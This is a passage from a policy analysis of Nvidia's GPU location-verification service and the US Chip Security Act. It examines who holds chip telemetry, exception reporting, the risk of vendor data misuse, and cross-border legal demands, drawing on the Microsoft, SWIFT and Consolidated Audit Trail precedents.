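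In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Narrowing the limit in the example to 32 kilometres would require a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, which would take a nearby server and a very fast network. Even at that accuracy, a location check would not detect that someone had moved 500 chips to a warehouse across town, ready for shipping.

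It isn't clear how Nvidia determines a GPU's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays, but Nvidia's own list of the data its agent collects includes no such measurement. Nvidia may measure the delays on its servers instead, but then customers could not check the location record by reading the agent's code.

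### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia introduced location checks reluctantly. In August 2025, after Chinese officials had questioned it about possible backdoors, it published a statement opposing any hidden way to access its chips or shut them down remotely. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In December, Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence. It described the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware.

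The service then became less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia required cloud companies in the region to join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status. The requirement of 30 November 2026 extended compulsory monitoring to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States, but Nvidia did not give a start date.

Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips "for BIS audits". Customers can already request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The Malaysian company could give this report to BIS, which could confirm without access to Nvidia's database that nobody had altered it since Nvidia signed it. The signature would not prove that the original readings were correct.

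This is a fairly good way to divide custody. Nvidia stores the data, but the customer decides when to disclose it, and the government sees one report at a time. The customer's choice is limited because a company that refused an audit could lose its next shipment. BIS could also try to get the data directly from Nvidia. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it was forming a national security team, staffed by former government officials, that would work with the intelligence community. The team might only share tips about smugglers, but customers cannot know how much of their data it will use.

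The service covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while Nvidia said in May that its own cloud business had hundreds of thousands. The Malaysian company's 16,000 accelerators alone would add about 16% to the service's total, so the requirement could greatly enlarge Nvidia's collection of location records.

Companies may readily accept monitoring if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval. He also worried that the new US rules on chips and remote access could end up "vilifying an entire region". The reseller and the cloud company can weigh being monitored against getting chips, but the bank that rents a few hundred of the Malaysian company's chips has made no agreement with Nvidia.

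### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill has since become longer and more cautious. The table compares the *Chip Security Act* with the version he offered as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| Subject | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
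|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on exported chips | Any mechanism that reliably verifies whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Possible methods | Not specified | On-site audits, company attestations, ping checks or others |
| Reports of problems | Licence holders must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion |
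| Government record | Commerce may record each chip's location and end user | The same |
| Who must supply the record | Licence holders | Companies that design, make, sell, guard, distribute or export the chips |
| Confidentiality | Commerce must "prioritize" it for later mechanisms | Export control confidentiality law applies |
| Data localisation | No provision | Commerce must propose how the rules will work alongside foreign data laws |
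| Kill switches | Commerce must study ways to modify smuggled chips | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Chips inside the US | Covers exports and transfers abroad only | Explicitly excluded |

The June version gives Commerce more choice about how to check chips. Attestations are mainly for companies with US headquarters and their subsidiaries, which would certify that all their chips were accounted for and under their continuous control. Microsoft could probably provide one for a data centre in Johor. The Malaysian company could do so only if the Commerce Secretary judged it reliable, so it would be more likely to face ping checks or inspections. Nvidia might then have detailed records of the Malaysian company's data centre but only a signed statement about Microsoft's, even if the two were next to each other and used the same chips.

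If Commerce chooses ping checks, someone will have to run the servers that time the replies. The June text calls for a "trusted landmark server" but does not specify who should operate it. An independent operator would need little more than a chip's public key and internet address, and it could record a pass or fail without collecting utilisation data.

Both texts leave room for a stronger system later. In May 2025 Huizenga wanted Commerce to study "workload verification", which would check what a chip was computing, and ways to change how smuggled chips worked. The June version no longer lists either subject for study, but it still lets Commerce examine any other method it considers appropriate.

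The Chip Security Act would not forbid Commerce to require kill switches under other export control powers. Under the June text, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The Act would therefore not order Commerce to require one, but the same list of provisions expressly preserves the other export control powers. A company that wanted a firm guarantee would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require".

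### Exception reporting and the power to keep a record

Supporters of the Act describe it as exception reporting, in which companies keep location data unless something goes wrong. Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder would report to BIS only if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering. The June version would let Commerce require a report if a security mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited destinations and a reasonable time for repairs had passed.

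Suppose 160 of the Malaysian company's 16,000 chips fail to respond to a monthly check. Most are broken or switched off for maintenance, and after two weeks the company can account for all but 20. BIS would receive a report on those 20, while the location records for the other 15,980 would stay with Nvidia or the cloud company, so anyone who stole BIS's records would learn very little about the data centre.

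The time allowed for repairs has to be long enough to filter out ordinary faults and short enough to catch smugglers. A chip could reach Shenzhen in two weeks, but requiring a report on the first day would overwhelm BIS with false alarms. One compromise is to require immediate reports when many chips disappear at once. Smugglers usually need many chips to make a trip worthwhile, though they could still avoid an immediate report by removing a few each week.

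However, both versions of the bill also let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of the chips covered by the Act, including each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. Neither version limits this power to chips that have failed a check. Commerce could therefore leave the data with companies for years and then order them to hand over a full list, without a new vote in Congress.

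The June version extends the power to nearly everyone who handles the chips. The May 2025 bill would have let Commerce demand the information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The June version adds chip designers, so officials could ask Nvidia for data about thousands of sites instead of asking each exporter. Contract manufacturers that only build chips to other companies' designs are exempt from the requirements for security mechanisms.

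It is also unclear who counts as an "end user", because neither text defines the term. If it means the data centre's owner, the government's list would name the Malaysian company. If it means whoever is using the chips, the list would also have to name the start-up and the bank, and change whenever a contract ended. Export officials would probably start with owners because a list of tenants would be hard to keep up to date. But the November rule on remote access already requires data centres to find out who owns their large tenants, so some of the work of listing tenants would be done.

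The June amendment improves confidentiality by applying section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which protects BIS licence files from public release. The May 2025 bill required Commerce only to prioritise confidentiality, and only when adding further security mechanisms. The June text still allows Commerce to share the list with other agencies and sets no date for deleting old entries.

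The June text also makes the record harder to challenge by applying section 1762 of the same law, which exempts most export control decisions from the statute companies normally use to sue regulators. The amendment requires public consultation on the new rules, including on how companies should share information securely. But a cloud company that thought Commerce was collecting too much might have no easy way to challenge it in court.

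Data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain records inside a country, could lead to a return to exception reporting. Under the June text, Commerce is to be flexible where such laws exist. If a country barred the Malaysian company's competitor from exporting machine data, the competitor could run the checks locally and send BIS only the failures. Nvidia might have to open a separate data store in that country, which would reduce how much a thief could take from any one store but make it harder to notice the same serial number in two countries.

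Congress could remove most of the tension by limiting the record to chips that have failed a check or are part of an open investigation. There is a case for keeping the broader power, because a complete list would help BIS choose sites for surprise inspections. If Congress wants that list, it should set a deletion date and rules on access. It should also say openly that the list is complete, because calling the system "exception reporting" would mislead companies about who might hold their data.

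### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. In November the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's defence package.

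On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott had been the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that Congress could release the final defence package within days. Faisal counted three export control bills, presumably the same three as in November. The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if the final package includes it, but negotiators may have changed the June wording.

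### Nvidia as custodian

Nvidia can do some things neither a cloud company nor BIS could do easily. It issued the serial numbers, so it can recognise one it never assigned. It can also compare location records from different customers. If 500 chips Nvidia sold to the Malaysian company began reporting from another customer's building in Thailand, neither cloud company would necessarily notice, but Nvidia could. It already checks some customers' sites after delivery, and it can refuse to sell more chips to a company that will not explain a discrepancy.

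Nvidia can monitor only its own products. Data centres also use chips from AMD and Google, and a customer could avoid monitoring by moving training to those. Fleet Intelligence would also be a poor substitute for a chip registry if Nvidia required it only of neoclouds, since smugglers could buy through a university or an ordinary company.

The company's interest in sales is a more serious problem. Nvidia earns money from a chip whether or not the buyer later smuggles it, and discovering a large diversion could lead to investigations and lost customers. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quoted chief executive Jensen Huang's public claim that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The letter contrasted this with Culper Research's allegation that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, partly through illegal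 diversion. Culper is an investment firm that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Nvidia's data could help settle the question, but Nvidia has a lot to lose if Culper is right.

Exception reporting makes this conflict worse because the company that stores the data also decides which anomalies to report. If Nvidia waited three months before treating a silent chip as missing, its reports would look reassuring while smugglers had plenty of time to move the chip. In November 2026 Nvidia created a board committee to oversee export controls, and it is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to both the board and Huang. These changes may help, but BIS should still set the reporting rules and test a random sample of the chips Nvidia has marked as present.

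Nvidia's store would also attract attackers, since it combines data from companies in many countries. The latest release of Fleet Intelligence lets customers retrieve all their data through a public interface, and adds a firewall and limits on how quickly anyone can make requests. Customers can restrict each access key to one of three levels. Someone who stole a key with full access to the Malaysian company's account could still download a year of readings on the start-up's training runs. A key for location checks that gave access only to serial numbers and pass-or-fail results would be much less valuable to steal.

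### What a vendor can do with other companies' data

There is no public evidence that Nvidia has misused Fleet Intelligence data for commercial gain, but it has opportunities to do so. For example, the agent reports the maker and model of each machine's central processor. Nvidia also sells central processors, so its sales staff would benefit from knowing which customers buy AMD's.

Nvidia also has a financial stake in the market it would monitor. It has invested in CoreWeave in the United States, Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain, all of which rent out AI chips. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a deal, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia would, until April 2032, buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. Nvidia therefore gains when CoreWeave wins customers. If the Malaysian company competed with CoreWeave for a contract, Nvidia could see how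 many of the Malaysian company's chips were idle and infer how badly it needed the business.

The closest parallel with better evidence of alleged misuse is Amazon, which runs an online marketplace for independent sellers and competes with them by selling its own goods. In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had looked up sales data on individual sellers when developing Amazon's own products, including a car-boot organiser. Amazon said this would have broken its rules, and it opened an internal investigation.

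The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, was already investigating. In November 2020 it took the preliminary view that Amazon systematically fed sellers' non-public data, such as orders and revenue, into the automated systems of its retail business, which used the data to choose products and set prices. The Commission based this view on a sample of more than 80 million transactions. Such routine use is a different problem from an employee snooping on one seller, because nobody has to open a particular seller's file.

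Amazon disagreed with the Commission, and they settled in December 2022 without a ruling that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised that neither its staff nor its software would use independent sellers' non-public data to compete with them. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking the commitments. The five-year data promise is due to expire in December 2027.

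Facebook, now Meta, offered a free app called Onavo Protect, which it advertised as a way to keep people's data safe. The app also recorded which other apps people used and for how long, and Facebook used this information for market research, including to identify companies it might buy. In July 2023 an Australian court ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay a total of A$20 million for failing to tell users clearly about this. Like Onavo, Fleet Intelligence is a free tool that sends a large company detailed information about how its customers use other firms' services. No other similarity is known, and Nvidia is much more open about what its agent collects.

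The Amazon settlement suggests a possible rule for chipmakers. It could bar Nvidia's sales, pricing and investment staff, and any software that allocates scarce chips, from using readings the company collects for export control. An outside monitor could check the access logs and the software's inputs. Neither version of the Chip Security Act includes such a rule, even though either would give Nvidia a legal reason to collect the data. A simpler safeguard would be to let customers meet the requirement with a stripped-down agent that sends no utilisation readings.

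### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, however, it announced that it would require its own customers to use a location verification tool, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain for the newest chips. The objection is stronger for older chips without attestation and for small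 chipmakers with no such service.

In an August 2025 statement, Nvidia objected to backdoors because any secret means of access would give hackers a way in. This is a good argument against a remote kill switch, and the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave the government built-in access to encrypted calls, drew similar criticism. The argument applies much less to a location check, in which the chip signs a message and accepts no instructions. The software that collects the replies can still contain flaws, and Nvidia's release notes list several security fixes. A check that needs less software on the customer's machine would be safer.

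Companies also fear that monitored American chips will lose sales to foreign ones. The June amendment addresses this with a yearly assessment of foreign competitors and a provision letting Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness. Waivers should be rare, because Commerce would also have to find the requirements inconsistent with national security, show that its existing powers had failed to solve the problem, and notify Congress 30 days in advance. Buyers who dislike the monitoring may care more about Nvidia's access to their utilisation data than about the location check, so collecting less data could also ease some of the concern about lost sales.

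Other critics think the Act is too lenient. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or made at short notice. A data centre that knew the date could bring chips back, or hide ones it should not have, before the inspectors arrived. She also objects to the longer deadlines in the newer text. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her point about inspections is sound, and location records would help fix the problem. If 300 chips in Johor came back online the day before a scheduled visit and stopped reporting the day after, someone outside Nvidia could see this in the company's log of each chip's last contact, provided they could request it.

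## Foreign demands for records held by companies: Microsoft, SWIFT and Nvidia

Fleet Intelligence collects readings from data centres in many countries in Nvidia's cloud service, and any government with power over Nvidia can order it to hand them over. Courts and diplomats have argued about such orders for two decades, mostly over emails and bank transfers. The outcomes have depended largely on which company controls the data and where it does business, and less on where the servers are, though server location helped in one important case.

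### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account information it stored in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were stored in Dublin. Ireland later told the appeals court that it would have considered a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States.

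The Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016) describes facts that make foreign storage look like a weak barrier. Staff in some of Microsoft's American offices could retrieve an account's data from any of the company's servers worldwide. Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country a user entered when signing up, and did not check the answer. A drug dealer in New York could therefore have had his emails stored in Ireland by entering Ireland as his country.

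Prosecutors argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which obliges a company to produce documents it controls wherever they are. The magistrate judge and then the chief judge of the same district court agreed. On 14 July 2016 the appeals court reversed them, because US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not mention warrants for data abroad.

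This narrow ruling protected the contents of customers' emails, but US courts had long applied a test of "control, not location" to subpoenas for other documents, as LexBlog pointed out at the time. Nvidia's telemetry and a cloud company's bills are probably closer to ordinary business records than to private letters, so even in 2016 an American company could not have counted on foreign storage to protect them.

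### What the CLOUD Act changed

The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress changed the law before the justices ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires providers of communications and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States (PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2713* reproduces the text). On 17 April the Court held that the new law left the case with nothing to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

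The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", as Georgetown Law notes. Control is fairly clear when an American company runs a foreign data centre through a subsidiary it owns outright, as Microsoft did in Dublin. It would be less clear if an independent firm in Johor stored the readings and Nvidia could only send it queries.

U.S. Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow an order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider might face, the importance of the data and whether investigators could get it in a less harmful way. Meanwhile, the provider must preserve the data but normally does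 not have to hand it over, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703*.

This procedure would not help the hypothetical Malaysian start-up. It covers only the contents of communications, and a log of how heavily a chip was used is not a communication. Under *18 U.S. Code § 2703*, a qualifying government must also have an executive agreement in force with the United States, and Malaysia has none. Nvidia could still ask a judge to respect Malaysian law under comity, an older principle by which courts take account of other countries' laws, but the judge would have wide discretion to refuse.

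Investigators can obtain usage records more easily than stored content. They need a warrant and probable cause to read stored emails, but the Stored Communications Act lets them obtain basic subscriber details with a subpoena, and fuller records with a court order based on "specific and articulable facts". Cloud companies' assurance that the CLOUD Act requires a judge and probable cause therefore applies much more to a customer's code and model files than to its usage history.

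Executive agreements let police in one country send orders for data about serious crimes directly to companies in the other, without going through its government. The statutory text published by GovInfo requires the partner country to offer "robust substantive and procedural protections" for privacy and civil liberties, and bars it from using the agreement to target Americans. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. Lawfare reported in 2026 that talks with Canada and the European Union had stalled.

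Britain used its agreement to send American providers more than 20,000 requests in two years, overwhelmingly for live interception, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026), which urges Canada to suspend negotiations on its own agreement. If Malaysia signed an agreement and treated chip smuggling as a serious crime, its police could go directly to Nvidia for location records, and American prosecutors could go directly to the Malaysian cloud company.

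### What Microsoft could not guarantee

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's agreement. He answered, "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it), according to the French Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*.

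Carniaux said that this had never happened. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he also said that Microsoft could refuse a US request only if it was formally unfounded, and that the company had to ask the American authorities for permission before telling the customer. A customer who cannot learn of an order has to rely on the custodian's lawyers to contest it.

Members of the National Assembly tried again on 13 May 2026, with witnesses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon under oath. The French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records them asking Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, whether the company would be legally required to hand over French data once a judge had approved the order. She did not answer yes or no, but said that Microsoft contests such demands in court, that it had never disclosed a French public body's data to a foreign authority, and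 that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. Google's representative said more directly that the company obeys judges in every country where it operates.

These records of restraint are somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't check them fully. Google's witness said American law allowed the company to publish the number of demands under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. If a chipmaker published similar figures, a customer in Malaysia could not tell from them whether its own records had been demanded.

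### SWIFT moves its data

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, owned by banks, that carries the messages with which they instruct each other to move money. A message typically names the payer, the recipient and the amount. In 2001 SWIFT stored every message for 124 days at two data centres, one in the Netherlands and an identical one in Virginia, so that a disaster at either would not stop the world's payments. It carried about 2.5 billion messages in 2005, so Virginia would have held roughly

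2.5 billion × (124 ÷ 365) ≈ 850 million

at any one time, many of them about transfers between two European banks.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing large batches of messages from SWIFT's American branch and searching them for terrorists' finances. SWIFT negotiated some controls. Each search had to relate to terrorism, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's staff could watch them and object. But European bank customers knew nothing about the programme until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

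That September, Belgium's data protection authority found that SWIFT had broken Belgian privacy law by complying with the subpoenas. It accepted that they were binding in the United States, where SWIFT would have faced penalties for refusing. The authority closed the case in 2008 on terms much more favourable to SWIFT, after SWIFT and the Treasury gave further assurances.

SWIFT responded mainly by redesigning its network. From the start of 2010 it stored messages between European banks only in the Netherlands and Switzerland, while transatlantic messages still went to Virginia as well. The Treasury could have argued that SWIFT's American branch still controlled the European data, but it negotiated with the European Union instead, probably because it wanted the cooperation of a Belgian company and of governments whose police also used the results. Moving the data gave European politicians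 bargaining power, which they never gained from Microsoft's servers in Ireland.

EU governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, the day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament the right to veto it. Parliament vetoed it on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196. Members objected to sending data in bulk and to European citizens' weak rights to challenge its use. The Treasury went without the European messages for about seven months, until a revised agreement took effect on 1 August.

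### Europol as gatekeeper

Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the Treasury has clearly identified the data, explained why it needs the data and made the request as narrow as possible. The request binds SWIFT only after Europol confirms this, and SWIFT then sends the messages to the Treasury. The agreement bans open-ended data mining, limits storage of unsearched messages to five years and places an EU-appointed overseer in Washington who can block individual searches.

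Europol's data protection supervisors inspected its checks on the requests in November 2010. They found that Europol had approved the first four written requests, although these were almost identical and too vague for anyone to judge whether they met the conditions. American officials had given Europol's staff more information orally, on condition that nobody took notes, so the supervisors could not verify the decisions. In later inspections, the supervisors found fuller written reasons but still described regular transfers of data on a massive scale.

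Europol was an awkward choice to approve the Treasury's requests because it stood to gain from them. It could ask the Treasury to search the data, and it received leads from the Treasury. A Malaysian agency that depended on BIS for tips about smugglers would have the same conflict if it reviewed BIS requests for the Malaysian company's records. A judge or data protection authority would be better placed to refuse requests, provided BIS had to give its reasons in writing.

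The overseer in Washington was probably the more useful safeguard, because the overseer checked searches for particular people rather than requests for millions of messages. Neither check could stop spying outside the agreement. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had separately targeted SWIFT's network. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and kept it in force.

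### China's summons of Nvidia

A government can demand answers from a foreign chipmaker without going to court, as China did with Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. According to a press report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. It told the company to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

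The regulator published no technical evidence for the claim, and Nvidia denied it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links the summons to the Chip Security Act, which appears to have added to Chinese suspicions. The regulator has given no public sign that it asked for other customers' data. But if it asked how a location check worked, a full answer could also teach smugglers how to defeat the check. Nvidia would have to weigh that risk against losing sales in a very large market.

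Chinese companies have a more direct duty to assist intelligence work under the National Intelligence Law. Article 7 places the same duty on citizens, and Article 10 lets the intelligence services act inside and outside the country. A French Senate report, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), relays an earlier inquiry's concern that the two articles together could expose foreigners' data held by Chinese companies. The law is broadly worded and does not specify how far the duty extends to a subsidiary abroad, so a customer would be unwise to rely on a narrow reading.

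China also requires official approval before anyone in the country gives data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. This rule, Article 36 of its Data Security Law, took effect in September 2021. Violators risk fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspension of their business.

This could conflict with the US rule of January 2026 that made customer identification a condition of some H200 sales to China. If BIS later asked a buyer in Shanghai who was using its chips, Chinese officials could treat BIS as a law enforcement agency, because it has investigators who pursue criminal cases, and refuse to let the buyer answer. The buyer could then break Chinese law by answering or lose its next shipment by refusing.

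American courts have not always excused companies because of such a conflict. *In re Sealed* (2019) concerned three Chinese banks whose records might have explained how North Korea financed its nuclear weapons. The banks said that Chinese law allowed disclosure only through a treaty request, and that obeying a US order would bring penalties at home. The court upheld contempt orders against all three, with fines of $50,000 a day. One of the banks had no American branch, but the government had demanded its records under the Patriot Act, which covers foreign banks that keep accounts at American ones.

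### Who could demand the Malaysian records?

The start-up's utilisation history could sit with Nvidia, with the Malaysian cloud company or with BIS. Each choice exposes it to different governments.

| Custodian | United States | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Subpoena or court order, wherever Nvidia stores the data | Order to a local Nvidia office that controls the data, or a treaty request | Pressure on Nvidia's business in China |
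| Malaysian cloud company | Order to a US subsidiary that controls the data, a treaty request, or refusal of chip licences | Domestic order | Order to a Chinese parent company or staff in China, if it has any |
| BIS | Already has the data | Can ask but not compel | Can ask but not compel |

US authorities can require a foreign provider's American subsidiary to hand over any data it controls, including data its parent stores abroad, according to a law firm's analysis in Global Data Review (2019). If the Malaysian company opened a sales office in San Francisco, a US court could therefore demand records held in Johor, provided the office's staff could log in and retrieve them.

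BIS custody gives the best protection against courts outside the United States, because governments are generally immune from each other's court orders. This does little to reassure the start-up, since the United States is a foreign government to it and would hold all the data. Malaysia's government would also have to ask the US government for information about Malaysian industry.

Laws would conflict mainly over certain kinds of record. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act restricts sending personal data abroad, with several exceptions, so a US order requiring the cloud company to hand over the passports of the start-up's directors could conflict with it. The Act would restrict the transfer of chip temperatures and utilisation readings much less, because they usually describe machines, not people.

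If a US court forbade Nvidia to reveal a demand for records of any kind, Nvidia might have to break a contract or Malaysian rule that required it to warn the customer.

The November rule requires the Malaysian company to check who owns a large tenant, which would create another conflict if the owner were Chinese. If the tenant's parent kept its shareholder records in Shanghai and knew that they would go to BIS, it might say that Article 36 prevented it from sending them. The Malaysian company would then have to turn the tenant away or apply for a licence with incomplete information.

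Malaysia could deliberately increase the conflict between its law and American demands by adopting rules for telemetry similar to the EU's. The EU requires cloud companies to take steps against unlawful foreign government access to non-personal data held in Europe, and recognises foreign orders for personal data only if they rest on an international agreement. A similar Malaysian law would give Nvidia a better argument in an American court. The Chinese banks had such an argument and still lost, so the law would work best if Malaysia also offered a quick way to handle legitimate requests.

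### Local storage, customer keys and contracts

Storing records in Malaysia would help against foreign demands if the custodian had no staff or subsidiary elsewhere that could retrieve them. If Nvidia opened a data store in Johor, as it might to satisfy a localisation law, American courts could still order the company to produce the records. Malaysian police would also find it easier to demand them, so a customer that fears its own government may prefer the data to be abroad.

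Even with careful localisation, some data tends to stay in the company's home country. After Microsoft moved an account to Dublin, it kept the user's name and country, and some technical data for testing, in the United States. Nvidia might likewise keep a central list of serial numbers to spot duplicates, and that list would show which company had which chips.

Encryption works better if only the customer has the key. De Bilbao told the National Assembly that an order to Microsoft would then yield only unreadable text. Richard reports that France's cybersecurity agency is less confident, because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud as well. A government can also order the customer to unlock the data, or press the company to change its product. Britain pressed Apple to change its product, and Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing its strongest encryption for cloud backups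 from British users.

Compute records face a further limit, because a location check is useful only if somebody can read it. Nvidia could leave serial numbers and pass-or-fail results readable and encrypt the utilisation history with a key that only the Malaysian company held. Nvidia could then no longer use that history to predict hardware faults unless the customer chose to share it. An order to Nvidia would reveal that 16,000 chips were in Johor but not that the start-up was 20 days into a training run.

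Contracts can require a custodian to contest orders, warn customers when the law allows and keep data in a particular region. Microsoft has promised European clients since January 2025 that their data will stay in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Such terms delay disclosure and may deter badly drafted requests, but they cannot override a valid court order. At most, the customer could claim damages afterwards if it learned of the disclosure.

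France requires its most sensitive public data to be held by cloud providers that are not subject to foreign law. Richard found that services certified to this standard cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. Malaysia could do something similar by having a local body run the servers that time chips' replies and store the results. BIS could still refuse to license more chips until that body shared its records.

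Deleting records sooner may be a simpler way to protect the start-up than any of these measures. If the Malaysian company cut Fleet Intelligence's default retention period from 365 days to 30, an order served on Nvidia would usually produce a month of the start-up's history instead of a year. The company would have to choose the shorter period in advance, because the US government can require a provider to keep the records it already has for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks an order.

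## The Consolidated Audit Trail: a trading database run by an industry body

Banks own SWIFT, and American stock exchanges jointly own a much larger database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It records every order to buy or sell shares and options listed in the United States, including orders that traders later change or cancel. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, made the exchanges build it. On 20 November 2026, after years of argument over cost and privacy, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

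The CAT is a useful test of independent custody because it keeps commercially sensitive records outside the government while letting officials search them. However, it is only partly independent, because it records trading on its owners' markets.

### Why the SEC wanted one database

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because they had to assemble the orders from many sources. The SEC proposed a combined record of orders on 26 May 2010, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It had probably started work before the crash, since the proposal came only 20 days later. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012.

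Regulators already had "blue sheets", trading records that brokers supply on request, but these cover only completed trades. They therefore cannot expose spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone accepts them.

Brokers and exchanges report each step in handling an order to the CAT by 8 a.m. the next day. The system links the steps under one identifier, so an investigator can follow an order from the customer's broker through other firms to an exchange. Regulators get the raw data within two days and a corrected, linked version within six, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

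### Owners, operator and users

Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC runs the project. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations own it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). These owners are "self-regulatory organisations", which police their own members under SEC supervision, but most are also businesses that compete for trading. One owner, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), supervises brokers. Its subsidiary FINRA CAT operates the database as a contractor.

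Staff of the SEC and the self-regulatory organisations may search the CAT for regulatory purposes. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reported that the system must support at least 3,000 users at once, including the operator's employees and outside contractors. Brokers must supply records but have no vote on how the company runs the system. An advisory committee represents them, but the owners can ignore its advice or meet without it.

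### Volume and cost

| | 2016 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (first budget for 2025) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | About $1.61 |

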